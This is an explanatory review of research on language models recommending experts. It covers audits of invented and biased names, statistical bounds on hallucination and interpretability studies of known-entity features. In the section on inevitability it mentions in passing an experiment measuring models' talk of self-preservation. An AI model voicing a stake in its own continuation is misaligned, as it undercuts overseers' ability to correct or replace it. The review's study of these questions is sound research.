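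Asking for equal numbers of men and women produced more women, but fewer of the names matched a physicist. Of the gender instructions, asking for only women gave the least accurate lists, while asking for only men made little difference. Among the ethnic groups, accuracy fell most for lists of Black physicists, and it also fell when the prompt asked for people with fewer than 1,000 citations. A general request for a "diverse" list improved the balance of men and women but not of ethnic groups or levels of prominence.

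The models had thousands of real women to choose from. According to the first audit, condensed matter alone has about 86,000 APS authors, of whom 14%, or some 12,000, are women. A list of 100 needs fewer than 1% of them. The errors more likely arise because a model can recall only the most prominent women and then fills the remaining places with plausible names.

The researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. With search, the share of real names stayed about the same or rose slightly. Search usually reduced the number of usable lists, made the names vary more between runs, and narrowed the mix of genders and ethnicities. One clear benefit was that Pro declined nonsensical requests, such as for physicists similar to a politician, more often when it could search.

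Search helped far more in Ibrahim and Zaki's study of family doctors, where few of the names were right without it. The difference is probably that Gemini already named real physicists about 90% of the time without search, which left little room for improvement. Search may also have found physicists too young to be in the APS records, which would have hidden some of its gains. The main comparison covers only whether the physicists exist, and not their field or career stage, where search could have helped most.

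Espín-Noboa and Méndez found no intervention that improved both accuracy and parity with the whole population of APS authors. This is because most of those authors are obscure, and models are most accurate about famous people. An instruction to favor less famous people can bring the list closer to the population, but it also leads the model to name people it recalls poorly. Web search shifts the list toward famous people, because the people easiest to find online tend to be senior and to work in rich countries.

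Other methods can avoid this conflict. A program that drew names from the APS database could match the population exactly without inventing anyone, and the researchers suggest giving models access to structured scholarly records.

Some of the parity results also follow from the definition of parity. Most APS authors are men, so a list of only women must score badly for parity, even if the user asked for one and every name on it is correct.

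### Forty-three models and six disciplines

Physics might be unusual, and the first two audits used only English prompts. In *Whose Name Comes Up? III*, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) tested 43 models on biology, computer science, mathematics, physics, psychology and sociology. Each prompt, written in English, German or Spanish, requested one, five or ten professors, either junior or senior. It described the user as a doctoral student looking for an advisor or a director looking for someone to hire, in Canada, Ecuador, Germany, Japan or South Africa. Each model received all 2,160 prompts ten times, for 928,800 queries in all, and about 86% of the answers were usable.

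The researchers looked up the names among 6.7 million scholars from Semantic Scholar. They then estimated how much of the variation in each score was associated with the choice of model and how much with each part of the request.

| Score | Model | Number of names requested | Junior or senior | User's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person exists | 23% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Right field | 6% | 24% | 0% | 2% |
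| Right career stage | 2% | 6% | 31% | 2% |
| Works in the user's country | 3% | 10% | 0% | 22% |

Among the factors measured, the model mostly determines whether the recommended people exist, and the request mostly determines whether they fit it. Switching to a better model may therefore produce fewer invented names but about as many real people who don't fit the request. The strongest models tested included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the finding might not hold for newer ones.

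Asking for five names instead of one lowered the share of experts in the right field by about 30 percentage points, and asking for ten lowered it by about 42. The first name may often be the person everybody associates with the subject, and each additional name has to be someone less obvious. Asking for a senior professor instead of a junior one raised the share at the right career stage by 33 points.

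The mechanical rules again exaggerate some of these failures. A junior professor had to have first published within the past ten years and a senior one at least 20 years ago, so anyone in between counted as wrong for both. But many academics publish their first paper as doctoral students and hold temporary posts before they become professors, so a real junior professor could easily have first published 12 years ago. Similarly, an expert in physics education whose main field in the database is education would fail as a physicist, and physics did have the lowest score for field.

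The score for country is harder to interpret. Placing the user in Ecuador instead of Germany lowered the share of experts who worked in the user's country by about 30 points, while placing the user in Japan raised it by 18. But the prompt only included the user's location, not a request for a local expert, and a student in Ecuador might be happy with an advisor in Canada.

Prompts from Japan also produced the least varied and most heavily cited experts. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that databases sometimes merge several people with the same romanized name. That would make them look like one extraordinarily productive scholar, so errors in the records could explain part of the result.

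The language of the prompt and the user's role made almost no difference to any score. For example, a Spanish prompt about an advisor in Canada would probably get a list about as good as the same prompt in English. All three languages are European and have a lot of text online, so the finding may not hold for other languages.

Larger models gave less stable lists than smaller ones in the second audit, but more stable lists in the third. The two audits used different models and settings, and the third ran most of its open models in compressed form, so neither audit is a sound basis for choosing a model by its size.

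### Why famous names fit so many requests

The name of a famous physicist is a likely continuation of almost any request for physicists. Adding "early-career" changes the probabilities, but perhaps not enough to favor young researchers. Suppose the training text has 10,000 passages about a certain laureate, 100 of which discuss how the laureate's career began, and 20 passages about a promising young researcher, all on a first grant or a new laboratory. The laureate then has five times as many passages about an early career as the young researcher does. A model doesn't count passages, but training on these would still push it toward the laureate's name.

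Time makes the problem worse, because young researchers have had only a few years to accumulate mentions, and the people whom older text describes as rising stars may be department heads by now. Someone who first published after a model's training ended can appear in a closed-book answer only by luck.

The audits are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. In the first audit, about half of Gemma 2 9B's recommendations were Nobel laureates, who make up roughly 0.03% of the comparison population. In the second audit, requests for the "twins" of two famous scientists produced real physicists 81% and 87% of the time, compared with 69% and 62% for the "twins" of two randomly chosen scientists.

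When the models had little information about a person, they sometimes seem to have used the person's name instead of their research record. In the first audit, when asked for physicists similar to a little-known man with a Spanish name, the Llama models listed other Latino names rather than physicists with similar research.

Two studies instead give a model a name and check what it can recall. In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, which Espín-Noboa and Méndez cite, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5. Recognition rose with a scientist's citation count and was uneven across genders and regions.

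Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, extended the idea to 36 newer models and 4,685 people, tools, papers and other subjects. They gave each model a name with a short description, such as a person's job and field, and asked what it could recall. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed an answer only if it contained a correct and specific fact that nobody could guess from the description. Each subject's score, which they call NameRank, is the share of the 36 models whose answers passed.

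| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.92 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Putnam Fellows (winners of a US mathematics contest) | 0.34 |
| Gold medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Authors of the DeepSeek-V3 report | 0.10 |
| Authors of the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |
| Invented people | 0.02 or less |

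Winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal scored close to 1. Li and Shi conclude that models recognize people mainly through named works, such as a method or a tool, and that a medal or a place on a long list of authors adds very little. Citations and measures derived from them explained only about a fifth of the differences between researchers. Among researchers with equal citations, those at some institutions scored higher than those elsewhere.

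The comparison with medalists is a little unfair because the working researchers had to have a minimum number of citations, while many medalists never went into research. Li and Shi also state that NameRank does not measure merit, but it helps to explain why models leave out real experts. The engineers who built GPT-5 are presumably among the leading experts on systems of its kind, yet about nine in ten models could not recall one specific fact about a typical member of the group, even when given the name and role. Naming leading experts is harder, because the model has to produce the name as well.

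### How stable is the order?

A numbered list also implies that the first person outranks the second. For requests for the top 5 and top 100, Barolo and colleagues judged correctness only by whether the people existed, because they considered such rankings "inherently subjective". An auditor can still test whether the order stays the same across repeated requests, whether it agrees with a criterion the user named, and how strongly it favors people who are already prominent.

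The audits score stability by overlap alone, so a model that named the same five physicists and reversed them every time would get a perfect score. But overlap does set a minimum for how often the ranking changes. Two identical rankings must contain the same names, so their overlap is 1. If 60% of repeated requests produced the identical ranking, the average overlap would have to be at least 0.6. It follows that:

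Share of repeats with a different ranking ≥ 1 − average overlap

Applied to the second audit, this gives:

| Request | Average overlap | Minimum share of repeats with a different ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 physicists | 0.56 | 44% |
| Physicists of the 1950s | 0.45 | 55% |
| Top 100 physicists | 0.28 | 72% |
| Early-career physicists | 0.13 | 87% |

The true rates are probably much higher. Two lists that differ by a single name still overlap a good deal, and the same names can appear in a different order. For two full lists of 100, an overlap of 0.28 means about 44 names appear on both.

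Setting the temperature to zero makes the lists repeatable for some models but not others. In the first audit, where every model ran at zero, Mixtral returned the same names each time, while Llama 3.1 70B had an average overlap of 0.57 for the top 5 and 0.27 for the top 100. Zero temperature removes the random draw, but tiny differences in how servers carry out the calculation can still change which of two nearly tied names comes next, and the rest of the list may then change too. One would expect such near ties among the leading physicists.

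None of the audits had models rank people by a stated measure, such as total citations, so the models' lists can't show how well a model follows one.

Whether a model's "top five" deserve the title can depend on the measure used. In the first audit, the physicists on Mixtral's top-5 list stood on average at the 99th percentile of APS authors by citations but only at the 56th by h-index. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 99 and 71. A few very highly cited papers would produce such a gap, and so would incomplete records for physicists who worked long ago. Llama 3 8B's top five stood at the 96th percentile by both measures.

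### Is favoring the famous a mistake?

Averaged across the models in the first audit, the physicists on the top-5 lists stood at the 91st percentile by citations. Barolo and colleagues treat this sort of result as popularity bias, but there is a good case that such lists correctly answer the question. The models were asked for the "most influential experts", and influential people tend to have many citations. The comparison group is everyone who has published in an APS journal, including students who wrote one paper and left. A top-5 list that resembled that group would be a bad answer, so perfect parity for prominence would count against the model.

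On this view, some models favored prominence too little. The experts in Llama 3 70B's top five averaged only the 69th percentile by citations, which is hard to defend under any meaning of "top".

Barolo and colleagues reply that such lists reinforce cumulative advantage, the tendency of recognition to go to people who already have it. Visibility affects hiring, funding and collaboration, and if many users ask models for experts and get the same few names, those people will become still more visible. This is a serious concern about the effects of the answers, but it doesn't show that a given answer was wrong. A user who wants the five most influential physicists has a right to an accurate list of them.

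A preference for established names is harmless when the user wants established names, but the models also showed it when the user asked for early-career experts. In the second audit, only 15% of the names on early-career lists met that condition. Strict rules and old records may account for some of the mismatches, but no reading of "early-career" makes the result correct.

Prominence in a model's training text also differs from influence in a field. Li and Shi's results suggest that a distinctive project name helps a person more than a long record of solid work, and that a well-known institution helps even at equal citations. The first effect is defensible, since the inventor of a famous method is influential and citations miss a good deal of what matters. The second is harder to defend, unless people at well-known institutions have some influence that citations fail to capture.

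Scholars based in the United States make up about 30% of APS authors and more than half of the first audit's recommendations. That would be a distortion if they were also 30% of the most influential physicists, and a fair result if they were half. Comparing the lists with the most cited 1% of authors, instead of with all 468,090, would show which is the case.

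## Why a model states facts it could not have learned

Models do worst on people and papers that few texts mention. When they lack the knowledge, they usually supply a name anyway, which does more harm than leaving a gap. Kalai and colleagues explain this statistically in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. They prove that a model that closely imitates its training text will produce some falsehoods, even if the text contains none.

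### Using a model as a classifier

The proof shows that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. A model that writes only valid statements must give them more probability than it gives to errors, so anyone who can read those probabilities can use them to sort valid statements from errors.

Kalai and colleagues turn the sorting into a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements come from truthful text, in the proportions in which they occur there, and the other half are plausible errors chosen at random. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Theorem 1 links the result of this test to the falsehoods that the model writes:

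err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the model sorts wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model writes statements above the cut-off with how often truthful text contains those same statements, and takes the difference.

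If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model with no other evidence gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It classifies all the errors correctly and all the valid statements wrongly, so err_iiv is 1/2. The valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, and δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

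The factor of 2 arises because each half of the test carries half the weight. If the model wrongly accepts an error, that error comes up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. Now suppose the model wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 10% of truthful text, and so 5% of the test. If the model is calibrated, 10% of its output also consists of statements below the cut-off. Nearly all of that 10% is errors, because the valid statements are few and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

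The theorem must hold even for models that never make an error. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check three such models in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT. A perfect model passes the test, so its minimum error rate is zero. A model that always answers "I don't know" fails the test on almost every valid statement, but it is also badly miscalibrated, and the terms for these two failures cancel. A model that only repeats valid statements also passes the test.

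The notes assume that the repeating model has seen every valid statement. If 20% of truthful text is new to it, it rejects that 20%, so 2 × err_iiv is 0.2. But it also never writes that text, so δ is 0.2 too and the minimum is again zero. A model can therefore avoid errors by refusing to answer or by repeating what it has read, but either way its output stops resembling the text it learned from.

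### Facts that appear once

Theorem 1 doesn't specify how often a model will fail the test. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a figure from the training data. The hallucination rate is at least roughly the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of possible errors for any question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

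Here N is the number of training examples, and the result holds with at least 99% probability. The result assumes that users ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it.

The proof holds even if the model perfectly remembers everything it has seen, including facts it saw only once. The unavoidable errors concern facts it has never seen, and the singletons are used only to estimate how common such facts are.

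The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper on counting species. If we set aside one training example at random, its fact will be missing from all the others only if the example is a singleton. So if 20% of the examples are singletons, there is a 20% chance that the one set aside contains a fact the others lack. The next example from the same source should have about the same chance of containing a new fact.

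The rest of the proof uses what Kalai and colleagues call the "key trick". The training text contains no information about the unseen facts, so the proof can treat their true answers as if they were drawn at random after training. Before that draw, no model can tell true answers from false ones better than chance, so it gets half of these test cases wrong on average. Doubling that half, as in Theorem 1, gives the whole share of unseen facts.

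Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that remembers everything it has seen and guesses evenly about the rest. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the minimum error rate under these assumptions cannot be much higher than that.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives an earlier version of the result. It covers free-running text rather than answers to questions, and the model has no way to decline. The main example is a post about what somebody ate for lunch, where, when and why. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model would make up about half of the lunches it describes.

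### A corpus of authors

In a simplified, invented example, the training text contains a billion statements about who wrote a paper, and every paper is either obscure or famous.

| Papers | Number of papers | Statements about them | Share of all statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appear once | 200 million | 200 million | 20% |
| Appear 5,000 times each | 160,000 | 800 million | 80% |

The singleton rate is 20%. With a billion examples, the term with N subtracts about half a percentage point, and the number of possible author lists is so large that the term before it vanishes. If the model is calibrated, it will name false authors in at least 19.5% of its answers to questions that follow the same mix. (With only a million examples, the term with N would subtract 12 points, so the theorem needs a large corpus to be of much use.)

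None of these unavoidable errors concerns the 160,000 famous papers, so the error rate a user sees depends on which papers they ask about. It could be zero for someone who asks only about famous papers and would be close to 100% for someone who asks only about papers missing from the corpus. This agrees with the results of Zhong and colleagues, whose models gave mostly right names for the most cited papers and almost no right names for the least cited.

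The 20% is a share of statements, not of papers. In this corpus, 99.9% of papers appear exactly once. Kalai and colleagues illustrate their result with a case in which "20% of birthday facts appear exactly once", which a reader could easily take as a share of people.

### How well the premises hold

Real training text always contains errors, and models repeat some of them, such as popular misconceptions. The result is more interesting because it assumes perfect data, which rules out the explanation that models merely copy mistakes. Kalai and colleagues expect worse data to produce more errors, which is plausible, but Kalai and Vempala were more cautious. They allowed that some features of real text could lower the minimum, for example if documents that contain several facts make a model more accurate.

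Calibration is harder to check. The δ in the theorem is a weak requirement, because only the totals above one cut-off have to match. There is also good reason to expect a small δ after pretraining. If a model gave the statements above the cut-off too much probability in total, scaling them all down by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training tends to find improvements of that kind. The direct evidence is weaker. The preprint from OpenAI reproduces a chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before its later training and less so afterward, but the chart covers multiple-choice questions with four options, which are very different from free statements about people. Kalai and Vempala concede that calibration in their sense may be impractical to compute for many models.

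Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training small word-pair models on 10,000 film facts, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied the singleton rate, which is the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. As it rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This increase agrees with the theory, which permits a hallucination rate below the singleton rate here because miscalibration rose too.

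They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about the repeated facts. This cut hallucinations by up to 40%, and the reduction was significant in six of eight setups. The result suggests that miscalibration trades off against hallucination, at least in models far smaller or more narrowly trained than a commercial chatbot.

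Giving up calibration isn't enough to escape, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, start from the assumptions of the 2023 paper but drop calibration. They say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and prove that most of this probability is likely to fall on hallucinations:

Expected hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − most facts possible / number of unseen statements)

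If 10% of a model's output is new, and at most one in a thousand possible new statements is true, the expected hallucination rate is at least 9.99%. This result assumes that the model cannot distinguish true new statements from false ones. It also counts as a hallucination anything that the source of the training data could never produce, even if it is true.

Their experiment is less convincing as evidence about facts. They trained simple models on about 2,350 customer reviews, and people and language models judged whether each output could be a review. Innovation and hallucination rose together, but this test mostly measures whether the output is nonsense, not whether its claims are false.

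The assumption that facts follow no pattern fits birthdays much better than authorship. In the singleton result, the right answer to each question is drawn independently at random, so learning one answer never helps with another. But researchers often write with the same colleagues on the same subject, so the papers a model has read can help it guess who wrote one it has never seen. The minimum error rate would then be lower than the singleton rate. This also explains why the false names are so plausible, since a wrong guess based on these patterns still tends to name someone who works on the subject.

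For names, errors far outnumber valid answers. Even if 500 people would qualify as experts on coral disease, there are many millions of plausible full names. A yes-or-no question, such as whether Howard Whiteman works at Murray State, has only one possible error, so the theorem gives no useful minimum for the error rate. The version of Theorem 1 that covers questions divides the largest number of valid answers to any question by the smallest number of errors for any question. Including a single yes-or-no question therefore makes the result useless for the whole set, so the theorem should be applied only to questions of a similar kind.

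### Later training, abstention and retrieval

Developers train chatbots further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations, and this can move the models' probabilities away from those of the training text. The theorem still applies, but δ may then be large, and a large δ permits an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues say that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense. The singleton rate therefore can't predict how often a finished chatbot will invent a person. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors partly to tests that reward guessing.

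The 2026 version of the theory allows for abstention by treating "I don't know" as a valid answer to every question. A calibrated model gives that answer as often as it appears in the training text. If writers decline a certain kind of question 5% of the time, so does the model, whether or not its training included the answer. A useful model would decline exactly when the fact is missing from its training. Text written by people who mostly know their subject gives little indication of when that is, because what the writers knew differs from what the model learned.

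Once retrieval adds a university's staff page to the text that the model reads, the professor's name is no longer an arbitrary fact. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors about a document that the model can read, because a program could check answers against the document and discard any that contradict it. They also see a benefit in consulting a database while answering, even one built only from the training data. According to the OpenAI preprint, when a search returns no clear answer, the model again has to choose between guessing and declining.

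The theory also counts any response with at least one falsehood as an error. A list of ten experts with one invented person and a list of ten invented people each count as one error, so the theorem gives no estimate of how many names on a list are invented.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

The 2023 title says that calibrated models "must" hallucinate, but Kalai and Vempala warn in the paper against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. The OpenAI preprint goes further and limits inevitability to base models, which have only been pretrained. Its counterexample is a program that answers questions using a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program would be of little use as a chatbot, but it never hallucinates, which is enough to refute a claim about all possible systems.

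In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's answer and the true one. They use the theory of what programs can compute to show that no model can match every computable truth. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the proof's central technique as diagonalization. In its simplest form, you number all the programs that could serve as language models, and all the questions. You then define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from program 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from program 2's, and so on. Every program then gets at least one question wrong, whatever its design or training.

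*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens this result by showing that a single set of acceptable answers can be chosen so that every language model fails on infinitely many questions. As the title suggests, this may matter very little in practice, because a model could fail on infinitely many questions that hardly anybody asks and still be right almost every time.

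The two sides disagree mainly about whether "I don't know" can count as a hallucination. If it never did, a model that always gave that answer would never hallucinate, and the impossibility proof would fail. The proof therefore depends on counting at least some refusals as hallucinations. The OpenAI counterexample is valid if "hallucination" has its usual meaning of a plausible falsehood.

The computability argument also has little to do with invented professors, because the world has a finite number of professors and papers, and a table could in principle list them all. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* gives the proof as a reason to add retrieval and human checks, which are sensible for other reasons. But a language model connected to a fixed collection of documents is still a computable program, so if the proof rules out a perfect model, it also rules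 out a perfect combination of model and documents.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination to the transformer, the design behind most large language models. They argue that a transformer, which relates words to other words and keeps adding the next one, has "no option to suspend, defer, or abstain". Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they argue that people rule out many absurd continuations because they live in a world with time, moods and practical concerns, while a model has only the traces of these in text. They think search and further training can hide the problem, but only a different architecture could solve it.

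A language model always produces a next word, which is why it fills an empty place on a list with a name, but the next words can be "I don't know". When Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 63% of them. The architecture doesn't explain which facts a model gets wrong, since the same transformer that invents a birthday for an obscure person is nearly always right about the capital of France. Kalai and Vempala's result doesn't depend on the transformer, so a new architecture that learned to imitate text equally well would have the same minimum rate of hallucination on unseen facts.

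Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence is also slight. They give one GPT-4 output for each of seven philosophical categories, including a claim that Marie Curie discovered nuclear fission in 1950. They acknowledge that current models are less likely to produce another of their examples, in which Aristotle learns from Galileo. Their experiment on twelve models measured talk of self-preservation, not factual errors.

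A calibrated model therefore cannot avoid hallucinating when it answers from memory about arbitrary facts, some of which it has never seen. A system that can look facts up or decline to answer does not have to hallucinate, though how well real products do either has to be tested.

### When the model has seen the answer

The singleton account is weakest at explaining false references, the errors that matter most for lists of experts. Kalai and colleagues concede that references to books and articles should have a low singleton rate. Academics want people to find their work, so a paper tends to appear on its author's website, in a CV, in several indexes and in other papers' reference lists. Yet false references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala concluded that these errors are not statistically necessary, and suggested that models make them because they lack the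 capacity to store so many details.

They may have conceded too much, because for obscure papers, missing facts could still be a large part of the explanation. Zhong and colleagues found no match in open training text for the typical paper outside the most cited group, although their search missed many real appearances. Developers also remove duplicates, which lowers the number of times a model sees each paper.

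Kalai and colleagues put errors caused by a poor model, rather than by missing facts, in a separate category. Their example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. After "was completely out of", it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. If both are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. If a large language model was trained on text that names a paper's authors but stored the names badly, the resulting errors would also belong in this category, and more training examples of other papers might not help.

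The singleton argument assumes that a model remembers whatever it has seen. It therefore can't explain why GPT-4o often recognized author lists that it couldn't produce, or why the models that Calderon and colleagues tested failed to recall facts they had stored.

Theorem 1 is compatible with failed recall but doesn't predict it. Suppose there are a billion possible author lists for a paper, and a model gives the true list a probability of 1% and spreads the other 99% evenly over a million false ones. The true list's probability is far above the cut-off of one in a billion, so the model accepts it. The model also accepts the million false lists, but these are only a thousandth of all the false lists, so it separates true from false almost perfectly on the test. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of about 0.1%, while the model names the wrong authors 99% of the time. A model can therefore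 recognize the true list, usually fail to recall it, and still count as calibrated by the theorem's standard.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) suggests that such cases are common. In 16 to 47% of hallucinations by models trained to follow instructions, the model gave substantial probability to the correct concept but still answered wrongly. This share rose with model size.

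## What happens inside the model when it meets a name

The singleton bound concerns a calibrated model's answers as a whole, so it doesn't explain why a chatbot declines one question and makes up an answer to the next. To explain that, researchers examine the model's hidden states, which its layers update in turn. They look for features, patterns in these states that appear with one recognizable kind of text, such as apologies or the names of sports.

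### A default to decline

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable substitute for part of the network out of 30 million features and traced which features strengthened or weakened others on a single prompt. They then changed the strength of those features in the original model to see whether its answers changed as predicted.

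One of the researchers' prompts used the name Michael Batkin, which the model had no information about. When they had it continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When they put the question in chat format, it apologized and wrote that it could find no record of such a sports figure.

In the chat format, features related to sports made the name of a sport more likely, but a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues label "can't answer" outweighed them. Some features are active in any chat with a user, and they activate this group, so the model seems to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

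When a prompt contains a familiar name, such as "Michael Jordan", features about Jordan activate others labeled "known answer" and "known entity", which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model then answers "Basketball".

### A famous paper by someone else

The same mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the answer is not. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote. They propose that this happened in three steps:

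1. Karpathy's name activated several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did.
2. Those features suppressed the ones for unfamiliar names and for "can't answer", which removed the default to decline.
3. The model then had to produce a title, and a very famous deep learning paper was a plausible guess for a deep learning researcher.

When the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their own team and a less famous name, the model declined. They tested the explanation by changing the features:

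| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" | The model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | The model made up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" substantially | The model declined |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" | It sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" |
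| Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" | It still did not decline |

The Karpathy result supports the first two steps. The third is the researchers' interpretation of the answer, since they traced why the model failed to decline but not how it chose the title. The last row goes against the prediction, and most of the other changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The examples they published are the successes.

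Zhong and colleagues found that models make fewer mistakes about famous papers, but their prompt gave the models no way to decline. This may explain why the Karpathy error seems to conflict with their finding. When a model can decline, the riskiest names may be the moderately familiar ones, which are familiar enough to switch off its default of declining but not familiar enough for it to recall what the person did. None of these studies tested this directly.

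Errors that draw on a real association also seem harder to train away. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained a Llama model to decline 1,000 questions on which its false answers had no real connection to the subject, and to keep answering 1,000 others that it got right. The model then declined 82% of new questions of the first kind, but only 28% of questions on which its false answers came from real associations, as with Karpathy and deep learning. Training directly on questions with such associations raised the 28% to only 33%. The paper's proposed explanation is that the hidden states behind these errors vary too much from subject to subject for the model to learn one general rule.

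### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found features similar to Claude's in Google's Gemma 2 models, in *Do I Know This Entity?* They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if a model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest.

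They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were active on known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four types. The features that best separated the two were in the middle layers. The unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

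Each feature corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, and adding a multiple of that direction is called steering. On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-weight Gemma decline almost every time. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-name feature only slightly reduced refusals overall, but in one example it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

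Steering also changed attention, the process by which a model copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Turning up the unknown-name feature made the later layers draw less on the name, and therefore less on any facts stored with it. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features also changed how the chat version behaved. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training reused a distinction the model had learned in pretraining.

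### Does the model use these features?

Steering shows that a feature can change an answer, but not that it normally does. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the same two Gemma features normally do. As in the original results, the features distinguished known from unknown names, and steering raised refusals on unknown entities from 33% to 79%. But that steering adds a vector about twice as large as the hidden state.

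When Che and Li instead set the unknown-name feature to a high value within its normal range, refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. At the extreme value that steering reaches, they rose by 12 points. (This test changed only the last token of the name, while the original steering also changed the tokens after it, which probably explains why 12 points is so much less than the original 46.)

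They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and swapped feature values between them. If a feature fully caused the difference in refusals, copying its value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity one should reproduce the full difference, and copying the other way should remove it. They repeated the test with a broader direction, the average difference between the hidden states for known and unknown names.

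| What they copied | Difference reproduced | Difference removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the four single-feature results was distinguishable from zero, though a test with 148 pairs could have missed a modest effect. In Llama, adding the direction almost fully reproduces the refusals, but removing it hardly prevents them. This may be because other parts of the model carry the same information and compensate for its removal.

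Another experiment used two names for the same thing, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Models answer more accurately when a question uses the common name, here by 11.2 points. Copying the whole hidden state at the name recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the published known-name feature recovered none. The hidden state at the name therefore affects accuracy, but the published feature captures very little of that effect.

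Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap. From its fifth layer on, Gemma 2 2B perfectly separated questions about invented entities from questions about real ones. Yet steering the model along the average difference between the two made it fabricate more. Many of the invented names, such as the country of Norlandia, look fake, which may have made detection easy. But the model also distinguished obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly, so the signal doesn't depend only on odd spelling.

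Newer models have such directions too. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered Gemma-4-12B along a single familiarity direction. Steering one way raised refusals on well-known Polish entities from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way cut refusals on unknown ones from 73% to zero. This is stronger control than Ferrando and colleagues achieved because it works well both ways, but Che and Li's objection still applies because the method is still steering.

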